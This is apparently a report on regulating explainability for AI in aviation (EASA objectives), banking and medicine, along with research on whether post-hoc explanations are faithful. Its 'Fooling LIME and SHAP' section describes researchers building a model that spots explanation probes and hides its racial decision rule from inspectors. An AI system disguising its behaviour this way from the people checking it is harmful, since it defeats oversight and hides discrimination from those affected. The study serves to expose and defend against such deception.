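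The amount of human control also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The landing aid only advises a pilot, which makes it a better candidate for approval on performance than a system that flies the approach itself. But EASA cautions that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the pilot's ability to catch errors needs separate evidence.

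EASA only partly agrees with London. Learning assurance is meant to open the black box as far as practicable, and the agency has separate objectives for explaining a system to different people. If a model is too opaque for developers to meet all the objectives, EASA expects them to address the remaining risk in other ways. For the landing aid, they might add an independent instrument that warns the pilot when its output differs from the network's.

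Good average performance also does little to resolve a complaint about a single decision. Someone who is refused a loan and learns that the lender's model is right 95 per cent of the time still doesn't know whether it was right about her.

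## The case for setting explanation duties by purpose

An applicant who is refused a loan needs a reason for that one decision, while the regulator supervising the lender needs to know whether the model is sound across thousands of them. Supporters of setting duties by purpose want regulators to write these differences into their rules. A regulator would ask who needs to know something about a system, what they will do with the information and how much harm a mistake could cause, and would then require whatever meets that need. It could start now, without waiting for a single method that explains neural networks to everyone.

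ISO/IEC (2025) follows this principle in a technical specification that links explanation methods to different stakeholders' objectives. EASA has developed the idea in the most detail, and some bank and insurance supervisors are moving in the same direction.

### Nine objectives for engineers, certifiers and investigators

EASA defines explainability in terms of its audience, as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. Its 2024 concept paper turns this definition into numbered objectives for a company seeking approval. Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 mainly serve engineers, certifiers and investigators.

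Under EXP-01, the company lists everyone, other than users, who will need explanations during the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and assumed expertise. Daedalean's list for the landing aid might include its own engineers, EASA's certifiers, the mechanics who maintain the camera, and accident investigators.

EXP-02 requires the company to describe what each group needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help find bias left in the model, and support the case that it has no unintended behaviours. If Daedalean writes that the certifier needs "insight into the network", almost any heat map would meet that need. The certifier can judge an explanation more easily if the stated need is to know how far the predicted corners move when the threshold stripes are worn. Because the company drafts these descriptions, a certifier who accepts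 vague ones largely frees it from the duty before seeing an explanation.

EXP-03 requires the company to choose its explanation methods and document them. To explain an image network as a whole, EASA mentions pictures of what the network's filters respond to and inputs that most strongly activate part of it. For single outputs, it mentions saliency maps and local approximations such as LIME. It calls these examples illustrative and admits that explanation at either level is "a key area for current research". The methods must satisfy the needs listed under EXP-02, but EASA offers no test of whether they do.

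EXP-04 is more concrete. The system must indicate how confident it is in its output, based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty. EASA leaves the technique open. In a common one, the network produces two numbers for each coordinate, a best guess *m* and a spread *s*, and training minimises

(y − m)² / (2s²) + ln s

where *y* is the true coordinate. A larger *s* shrinks the first term, which penalises errors, but raises the second. For an error of *e* pixels, the rate of change with respect to *s* is 1/s − e²/s³, which is zero when *s* equals the size of the error. The network therefore does best if *s* matches its typical error on each kind of picture. If its guesses are usually 2 pixels out in haze and half a pixel out in clear air, *s* should settle near 2 and 0.5.

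The next three objectives require monitors. EXP-05 requires the system to check that its inputs stay inside the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. The distribution check matters because a picture's brightness and contrast may each be within limits while their combination, such as dim with very strong contrast, rarely occurred in training. EXP-06 requires a check that the outputs stay within the expected performance. The landing aid might reject four corners that could not outline a runway, or that jump a long way between frames. EXP-07 requires the system to check that its confidence is high enough. EXP-08 adds the monitors' results to the data that EXP-09 requires the system to record for later investigation.

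EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for all of this, but concedes that it may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. The explanation objectives therefore have to provide any transparency that is missing.

### What EASA wants pilots to be told

Engineers, certifiers and investigators want details of the model's inner workings, and EASA expects its requirements for these explanations to increase mainly with the harm a failure could cause. Pilots and air traffic controllers want explanations they can use while working. EASA covers these in separate objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, where the requirements depend on how much authority the system has.

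| Level | What the system does | EASA's example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Sharpens what the user perceives | Improved display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules for cockpit displays |
| 1B | Helps the user choose what to do | Assistant that proposes where to divert | Enough to support a decision the user still makes |
| 2A | Acts under the user's oversight, with a fixed division of tasks | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing | What it has decided or done, without taking too much attention |
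| 2B | Shares a goal with the user and can renegotiate tasks | Virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with one pilot | Enough to debate a plan and agree on one |

The duty to explain grows with the machine's authority until there is no user, and then it ends. At Level 3A, the system runs by itself unless a person overrides it, and that person needs enough information to know when to step in. At Level 3B there is no user, so EASA sees no need for an explanation during operation.

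The landing aid looks like a Level 1A system, because it shows the pilot where the runway is and leaves every action to her. She would get no special explanation at that level, even though EASA judges that the system could contribute to a hazardous failure. The certifier's file would still have to meet demanding requirements, because those depend on the hazard. But the levels measure how much the machine decides, not how much the pilot relies on it, and in poor light she may rely heavily on the display.

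Suppose fog closes an airliner's destination and a Level 1B assistant proposes another airport. EASA lists what a relevant explanation might contain: the goal, the assumptions behind the system's training, the weight of each factor, the circumstances considered, any trade-off between risk and cost, and the sources of the data. The captain might learn that the assistant gave most weight to fuel, used a weather report forty minutes old, and passed over a nearer airport because the airline has no maintenance staff there. She could overrule it for either of the last two reasons. Ordinary software can reliably supply the age of the weather report, but if the assistant is a black box, the weight of each factor would have to come from a method such as SHAP.

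EASA lets the amount of detail vary with the user's expertise, the urgency of the situation and the user's trust in the system. Adjusting for expertise and urgency is sensible, but adjusting for trust is risky. A user who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation, so the pilot who trusts it too much gets the fewest chances to notice a mistake.

EASA has separate objectives for when explanations are given. If a system can lower the undercarriage, EASA wants the crew to know before it does, because lowering the undercarriage changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards. EASA also counts what users learn in training as "latent explainability", since they will use it to interpret what the system does. This training requires somebody to understand the system's behaviour well enough to teach it.

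EXP-17 requires the company to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA gives paragraphs of advice on detail and timing but suggests no way to comply with the validity requirement. This is the weakest point in the scheme, because an explanation can be clear, brief and on time and still give a false reason.

### From guidance to rules

The 2024 objectives are not binding. EASA's November 2025 proposal is meant to turn them into detailed specifications that also meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for this work, names the 2024 concept paper as its basis. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning for later.

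In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists explainability among the proposal's main elements, alongside technical robustness and human oversight. The proposal keeps the initial limit on how critical a learned system may be and bars systems from learning in service. Developers have to retrain offline and put each new version through a documented change process, so an explanation of the model stays accurate until the next version. EASA adds that explainability should help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely, which is a more modest aim than explaining the system's decisions to them.

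The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this standard would exclude the landing aid's network however well Daedalean documented it. Under its own approach, EASA would admit the network at a limited level of criticality and ask what each group needs to know about it.

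*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's June 2026 draft, reports that the agency still separates explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators from those for users. The draft adds a Level 0 for systems that work in the background without interacting with a user, and brings language models into scope under strict limits. It also proposes a "net safety benefit" credit, which could lower the required assurance level by one step if a system makes flying safer overall, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. Because the certifier's explanation duty depends mainly on criticality, this credit might reduce that duty too. A developer could then be allowed to explain less by showing that its system performs well, which is close to what London wants in medicine.

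The stricter duties to users may not matter for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety, published in 2024, is a plan of work and has no counterpart to EASA's numbered explanation objectives. Both agencies think approvals should start with low-risk uses, and both distinguish models with frozen weights from models that keep learning. But the FAA warns against treating AI as if it were a person, while EASA's Level 2 has people and machines working as a team and bases the user's explanation on that relationship. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe American and European policies as complementary but currently different. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a file written for EXP-01 to EXP-09 will satisfy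 an American certifier.

### Tiers and waivers for banks

Banks have the opposite problem, because rules on model risk already apply to them and many of the newest models would not meet those rules. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, whose September 2025 paper gives their own views rather than those of the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Few of the guidelines mention explainability, but most implicitly require it. Many call for directors to understand a model well enough to challenge it, and all require validators to judge whether its design is sound. Banks must also apply the rules more intensively to riskier models, and complexity counts as a risk. Opaque models used for important tasks therefore face the heaviest demands for explainability, which they lack. CDBF's *Explainability of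 an AI system*, a Swiss commentary on banking law, concludes that these rules, if strictly applied, prohibit the most advanced models.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that the duty to explain a model should depend on how the model is used. Banks already rate their models by risk, and supervisors could ask for more explanation of the riskier ones. An internal chatbot would need little explanation, while a model that refuses mortgages would need a lot, because the bank has to justify its decisions to customers and a wrong output can be costly. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, already takes a somewhat similar approach. It examined explainability more closely where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, staff, auditors or FINMA itself.

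The paper also suggests requiring several explanation methods, since one is unlikely to serve everybody. For a lending model, a validator could use SHAP values averaged over many applicants to see which inputs generally matter most, while an applicant could use a counterfactual to see what would have changed their result. Serving different people is a better reason for using several methods than hoping the methods will agree, since agreement proved little in the case of the AND and OR cars.

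Before using a complex model, a bank might have to show why a simpler one would not be enough. It would compare the two in scenarios with substantially different inputs. Suppose a readable model catches 600 of every 1,000 borrowers who later default, and a black box catches 680 at the same rate of false alarms. If the black box loses that lead when interest rates double, the bank has a poor case for using it.

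The boldest proposal is a waiver. A supervisor could allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. The bank would also need safeguards, which could include:

- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results;
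- continuous monitoring of its outputs, with stronger data controls and human oversight;
- circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions;
- for uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, readiness to withdraw the model quickly once a flaw appears.

It is hard to see how a supervisor would apply the condition about the shortfall. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note that there is no generally accepted metric for the correctness or completeness of an explanation, so nobody can measure how far a model falls short. CDBF is also cautious about the idea of a limited gap. The bank can quantify the gain in performance, but the loss of explanation remains a matter of opinion, so the argument will tend to favour the model.

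Models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold get stricter treatment, because the bank profits if its model understates risk. A supervisor could allow opaque models only for certain kinds of exposure, or set a higher output floor. Suppose the standard formula puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at €10 billion and the bank's own models put them at €6 billion. The Basel III floor is 72.5 per cent of the standard figure, so the bank would have to hold capital against €7.25 billion. If the supervisor set a floor of 85 per cent for opaque models, the figure would be €8.5 billion. The floor limits the damage from a model that understates risk, even if nobody finds out why the model was wrong.

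### When no explanation is good enough

A duty set by purpose needs a rule for cases in which no available method meets the purpose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise several options from International Association of Insurance Supervisors guidance. An insurer could deploy only simple systems, or use a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model. It could consider a simpler model where the risk is high or the explanation tools are too limited. If a highly complex system still can't be explained to the desired level, the insurer should add safeguards, such as human oversight, and document them. This last option is much weaker than the others, and an insurer that has already paid for a complex system will probably prefer it.

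These rules are hardest to meet for models bought from outside suppliers, because the supplier may refuse to reveal how its model works. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has the strictest rule, which treats a bought model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. US guidance lets banks rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best information available. A bank using the same language model in all three countries might have to abandon it in the UAE but only test it in the US.

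Canada will soon show how such a duty works in practice. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) wrote that banks and insurers must prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. In the 2023 draft, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe it, OSFI expected validators to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model. In a separate report with the Global Risk Institute, OSFI named four considerations that determine how much explanation is enough: what needs explaining, to whom, how much depends on the model, and how complex it is. These considerations are sensible, but a bank that applies them may still have no method of producing the explanation they call for.

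### What a confidence score explains

EASA wrote nine objectives for engineers, certifiers and investigators. The last six, EXP-04 to EXP-09, require confidence scores, monitors and records. A system could meet all six without giving a reason for any output.

Suppose the landing aid makes 10,000 approaches and each time reports a 99 per cent chance that its corners are accurate enough. They are accurate enough on 9,900 approaches. The other 100 are all at one airfield with heavy tyre marks, where the corners are wrong every time. The score is perfectly calibrated overall but useless to anyone landing at that airfield. The monitors might also fail to detect the error, because the picture has ordinary brightness and contrast and the corners outline a plausible runway, though fifty metres too far along. Since the reported confidence is also high, the system would record three passed checks under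 EXP-08.

The same monitors could be very useful in fog or with a dirty lens. A pilot on final approach wants to know whether she can rely on the display now, and if a warning makes her abort the landing and try again, she doesn't need to know the cause. The European Cockpit Association worries that AI systems may produce made-up answers at the edge of their approved conditions without telling the user. EXP-05 addresses that worry directly, and EXP-19 requires that users receive warnings of unsafe conditions in time to act. For the pilot, monitoring can therefore serve the purpose of an explanation without being one. EASA itself describes the confidence score as only one element of an explanation.

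The certifier gets much less from it. A low score can show which pictures are difficult for the network, but not whether the network detects the runway by its edges or its tyre marks. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the 2026 draft treats the approved operating conditions as a "proxy" for the missing trace from requirement to code. An inspector who could once say which rule produced an output would now say that the output occurred within the declared limits. The hundred bad approaches would all be within those limits. The proxy is valuable because it shows a regulator where there is evidence about the system, but it does not explain any of those errors.

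The safeguards attached to a bank's waiver have the same limitation. A model that wrongly refuses the same applicant every time will pass a repeatability test, and a capital floor protects depositors but doesn't help the applicant. Setting duties by purpose at least suggests a remedy, because it separates the duty to the supervisor from the duty to the applicant. A supervisor could excuse a bank from explaining the whole model and still require a counterfactual for each refusal.

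EASA could similarly stop developers from offering monitoring in place of an answer to the certifier. Daedalean would state under EXP-02 that the certifier needs to know whether the network relies on tyre marks. Under EXP-03, it would either name a method it had tested on that question or admit it had none. EASA could still approve the landing aid on other evidence, such as flight trials at airfields with heavy tyre marks, but it would know which question remained open.

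## Whether after-the-fact explanations are accurate and help people catch errors

If Daedalean offers heat maps as evidence about its landing network, EASA needs to know whether the maps accurately show what the network did, and whether people who see them catch more of its mistakes. Researchers have tested both. Most of the experiments on accuracy date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that are small by today's standards. Later work has tried to fix some of the weaknesses these experiments revealed, and has proved that at least one cannot be fixed.

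### Maps that survive a scrambled network

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests based on this idea. In the first, researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back, and draw a new saliency map after each step. In the second, they shuffle the labels in the training set, so that a photograph of a boot may be labelled "shirt", and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than guessing on new pictures. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they do not explain how the properly trained network connects pictures with labels.

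Plain gradient maps, the original kind of saliency map, changed substantially in both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer instead of the pixels. Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by Guided BackProp, also failed. A simple edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training, produced images very similar to theirs. A runway is mostly edges, so Guided BackProp would probably draw a crisp outline of it even if the landing aid's network had learned nothing, and an inspector could easily find that outline convincing.

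After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a model's layers, the bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map of a bird photograph. But the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which against it. The rank correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so the picture's shapes appear in the map whatever the gradients are. A regulator who runs this test should compare the values numerically rather than judge the maps by eye.

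*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* objects that the test's outcome depends on the images. The 2021 paper used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided BackProp and plain gradients both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both produced clearly different maps for a random network. Guided BackProp therefore passes this version of the test, but a certifier looking at photographs with a single runway would be back in the situation where it failed.

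*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, which is closer to the landing aid's job than naming a bird. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image network built to be interpretable, whose maps changed greatly when its developers randomised the weights. A pass shows that a map depends on the network, but not that the map is right, because a map that changed arbitrarily with the weights would also pass.

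### Six methods and one defendant

Explanation methods that respond to the network can still contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on two tables of data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs.

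In one study, a neural network used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether the COMPAS risk score was high or low, and six explanation methods ranked those facts by importance. For several defendants, ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation, meaning that facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on news articles. When each method listed its 11 most important words, about a quarter of an average text, most pairs of methods put fewer than one word in ten in the same position.

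For photographs, agreement between the explanation methods depended on the size of the image parts being compared. LIME and SHAP, which both worked with patches, agreed on about 95 per cent of the most important patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the picture, showed almost no agreement on single pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.001.

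Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different quantities, such as the gradient at one point or a share of the change since a baseline. But people read all six lists as answers to the question "what mattered?". Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, most of them experienced with explanation tools, pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When SHAP was one of the two, they picked it two-thirds of the time.

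Taking a vote among methods is not much better. Schuster and Boge argue for relying on agreement because methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to make the same mistake. But the pairs that agreed most consistently in the COMPAS experiment were closely related methods with mostly the same weaknesses: plain gradients with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input.

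*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. The paper treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks, and consistency helps for that purpose. For a certifier, however, agreement that a developer has trained for is weaker evidence than agreement that arises without such training.

### Why a share of credit cannot predict a change

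The AND car and the OR car received equal shares although they behave differently when the radar fails. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is general. Suppose three lenders each score applicants by income alone. The baseline income is £20,000, and the applicant earns £30,000.

| Income | Lender A's score | Lender B's score | Lender C's score |
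|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £28,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £32,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

SHAP and integrated gradients must both attribute to income the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. That difference is zero for all three lenders, but an extra £2,000 of income would have no effect at lender A, help at lender B and hurt at lender C. The applicant can't tell from the zero which lender she is dealing with.

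The theorem has four conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline cases. If the model adds up separate effects, each input's share must depend only on that input's effect. The type of model must be flexible enough to bend as lender B's and lender C's models do, which is true of any reasonably large neural network. Finally, the question must be about what happens near the case being explained, while the baseline includes cases further away.

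Under these conditions, take any rule for reading the shares, for instance "a positive share means that raising this input raises the output". Let the sensitivity be the rule's worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and the specificity its worst-case chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves 1. The proof works by construction. For any behaviour near the case and any share at all, there is a model that has both, so two models can differ in exactly the respect the user cares about and still receive the same share.

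A worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary models. They trained ten networks for each dataset, varied one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the explanations could have predicted the change. Across eight standard datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. On simple tables, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, but the researchers tested only single pixels. A certifier would ask about a whole band of tyre marks, so the image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems.

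The theorem does not apply to some uses of attribution methods. Most of these methods give the right answer on linear models, though people can interpret those models without them. The plain gradient is always reliable for a small enough change to one input. For this one task, it is provably better than SHAP or integrated gradients, newer methods that some adopted as improvements on gradients.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model many times to test it. They mention a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That inference is not valid in general, and the researchers could have tested it by removing the criteria and recalculating. Daedalean could likewise add tyre marks to a few hundred pictures and measure how far the corners move.

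Retraining can also change which inputs a model relies on. Suppose a bank's data include income and monthly card spending, which rise and fall together. One training run may produce a network that relies mainly on income, and the next an equally accurate network that relies mainly on spending. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts income first for one network and spending first for the other. A stable ranking is the same for both networks, and a complete ranking must put one input ahead of the other. The core of the proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it.

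The effect can be large. For boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the credit given to two such inputs, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this ratio is more than five to one, although the formula needed a correction to match experiments. For the lasso, a linear method that tends to drop redundant inputs, the ratio is infinite. Lasso models are readable, so choosing a readable model does not avoid the problem.

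Completeness is the easiest property to give up. A bank can report that its model relies on "income or spending, which the data cannot separate", and the paper includes a template for disclosing such instability. The landing aid's weights stay frozen between versions, so an inspector would encounter the problem after retraining, when the ranking of causes might change even though the system flies the same way.

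### A racist model with an innocent explanation

The tests so far assume that everyone wants the explanation to be right. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) examined what a dishonest company could hide from an explanation. Using the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, they built a model that labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, then hid this rule from both methods.

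LIME and SHAP run altered records through a model, and many of these records don't resemble any real person. Slack and colleagues exploited this by training a second model to recognise the artificial records. Their system decided by race when a record looked real and used a meaningless column the researchers had invented when it looked artificial. The explanation methods therefore mostly tested behaviour that no defendant would encounter.

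Before the attack, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 for one defendant and everything else zero. After the attack, it gave race a weight of zero and the invented column 0.42. LIME ranked the invented column first for every defendant in the test set. The attack worked less well against SHAP. Race was no longer ranked first for 84 per cent of defendants when the researchers used one invented column, and for 67 per cent when they used two. The system designed to deceive SHAP also matched the original racist rule on only 91 per cent of defendants, compared with 100 per cent for the version designed to deceive LIME. The researchers got broadly similar results when they hid a model's use of gender in German credit data.

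The attack has weaknesses that a regulator can use. A system disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP, so disguising a system is harder for a company that doesn't know which method the inspector will run. The disguise against LIME also worked well only when the second model was good at spotting artificial records. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a method to resist such attacks. A simpler remedy in this case is a table of risk labels by race, which would have exposed the model because it labelled everyone in one group, and nobody else, high-risk.

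### Letting the company choose

A company doesn't need a trick like this to get a flattering explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank answering a customer who may sue. In an adversarial setting, the company has no incentive to reveal anything that would help the other side. It also makes several choices that affect the explanation, each of which looks reasonable:

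- It chooses the explanation method. On a standard dataset about incomes, SHAP gave a large share to the first of 12 inputs for one person, while a method based on counterfactuals put the most weight on the ninth.
- It chooses the settings, such as how LIME discounts distant cases or how a counterfactual search measures distance.
- It chooses the model. On a medical dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even where the predictions were the same.
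- It chooses the reference data that serve as SHAP's baseline. In an artificial example with two groups of people, switching from one group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one input to the other.

Counterfactual explanations leave at least as much room to choose which reasons to disclose. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant, all of which could be true. If an applicant would have got the loan with £10,000 more income, or with a different postcode, the bank can mention the income and omit the postcode. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression, so the choice of model affects which reasons are available.

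Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can check whether the bank's explanation fits its model only if she can run the model on cases of her choice. Once she can do that, they argue, she should ignore the explanation and test the model directly, for instance by comparing its decisions for men and women.

This argument is persuasive for discrimination, where the examiner knows what to look for. It is less persuasive for faults nobody has thought of, because an odd-looking explanation may prompt the right test. The argument also depends on who chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. A regulator could specify all three before seeing the model. Bordt and colleagues would rightly answer that no choice is uniquely correct, but the regulator only needs one that the company didn't pick. The company would still control the model. Bordt and colleagues limit their conclusion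 to adversarial settings and tabular data, and they accept that explanations are useful for finding faults when everybody wants to find them.

### Faults that nobody has thought of

In the experiment with wolves and huskies, the network relied on snow, which people recognise easily. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested less obvious clues. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the pictures in one category, and trained networks on them. They counted a network as faulty if adding the clue to other pictures made it assign more than 85 per cent of them to that category, and as normal if the figure was below 10 per cent.

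When the researchers knew about the tag and chose pictures that contained it, the heat maps highlighted it. The maps for the faulty dog networks scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for similarity to a map of the tag alone, on a scale where identical images score 1 and random images score close to 0. But the maps for normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.73 and 0.81, so an inspector who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the network was using it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

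The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and some saw the training pictures that had most influenced the output. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as stripes. The median answers for the faulty network were:

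| Explanation shown | People not warned of a possible fault | People warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people who had not been warned more doubtful of the network, but their ratings reached only the middle of the scale. Only people who were both warned and given TCAV rejected the network. TCAV also rarely attributed a decision to a clue that the network did not use. It has the best record here, though its users had to know which concept to test.

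*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some methods may be able to detect unknown clues, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on that task. If an explanation contains a trace of the fault, a statistical test might find it where a person would not. This could help a developer who compares many models, but it would do little for a doctor or a pilot looking at one picture.

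### Clinicians with a biased adviser

The largest medical experiment covered here gave people accurate explanations of bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from deliberately biased models.

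Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the ordinary model's predictions and explanations than without any aid. This gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves, so it overstates the effect of the explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

The explanations in this experiment were faithful to the model. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' own institution, the University of Michigan, reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who asked why bone density should indicate a lung or heart condition could have discounted the advice. Most evidently did not, or accuracy would have recovered. Faithful explanations are therefore not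 a sufficient safeguard, and a regulator has to test the people who use them as well as the method.

Other medical studies have found similar results, though few are rigorous. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the map, but the additional gain from the map was too small to distinguish from chance.

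Another of the eight studies tested three kinds of explanation on 118 people who were not medical experts. Counterfactual images did better than LIME and one other method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. GradCAM maps also rated highly for clarity and trust in a survey of 97 clinicians. Such ratings are poor evidence of safety, because clinicians who trusted the biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment would have done worse than those who did not.

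The more encouraging results may depend on which cases the researchers included. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a gain in accuracy, but used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people follow the advice more often would have improved their score.

Explanations can raise doctors' average accuracy while making them worse at catching a model's errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model reads 1,000 scans and is right about 900. Without explanations, doctors accept its answer on 80 per cent of the scans it gets right and 50 per cent of those it gets wrong, and whenever they overrule a wrong answer they find the right one. They are then correct on 720 + 50 = 770 scans. With explanations they become more trusting and accept 90 per cent of the right answers and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, which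 makes them correct on 810 + 30 = 840. A safety regulator would want overall accuracy and missed errors reported separately, because accuracy has risen by seven points but the number of model errors the doctors accept has risen from 50 to 70.

### Showing people the whole calculation

A readable model's explanation cannot misrepresent how the model works, but a reader still has to notice when something is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. Some saw its whole formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for all the apartments in the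 main comparisons.

People who saw the two-input formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, although following them exactly would have made their estimates more accurate.

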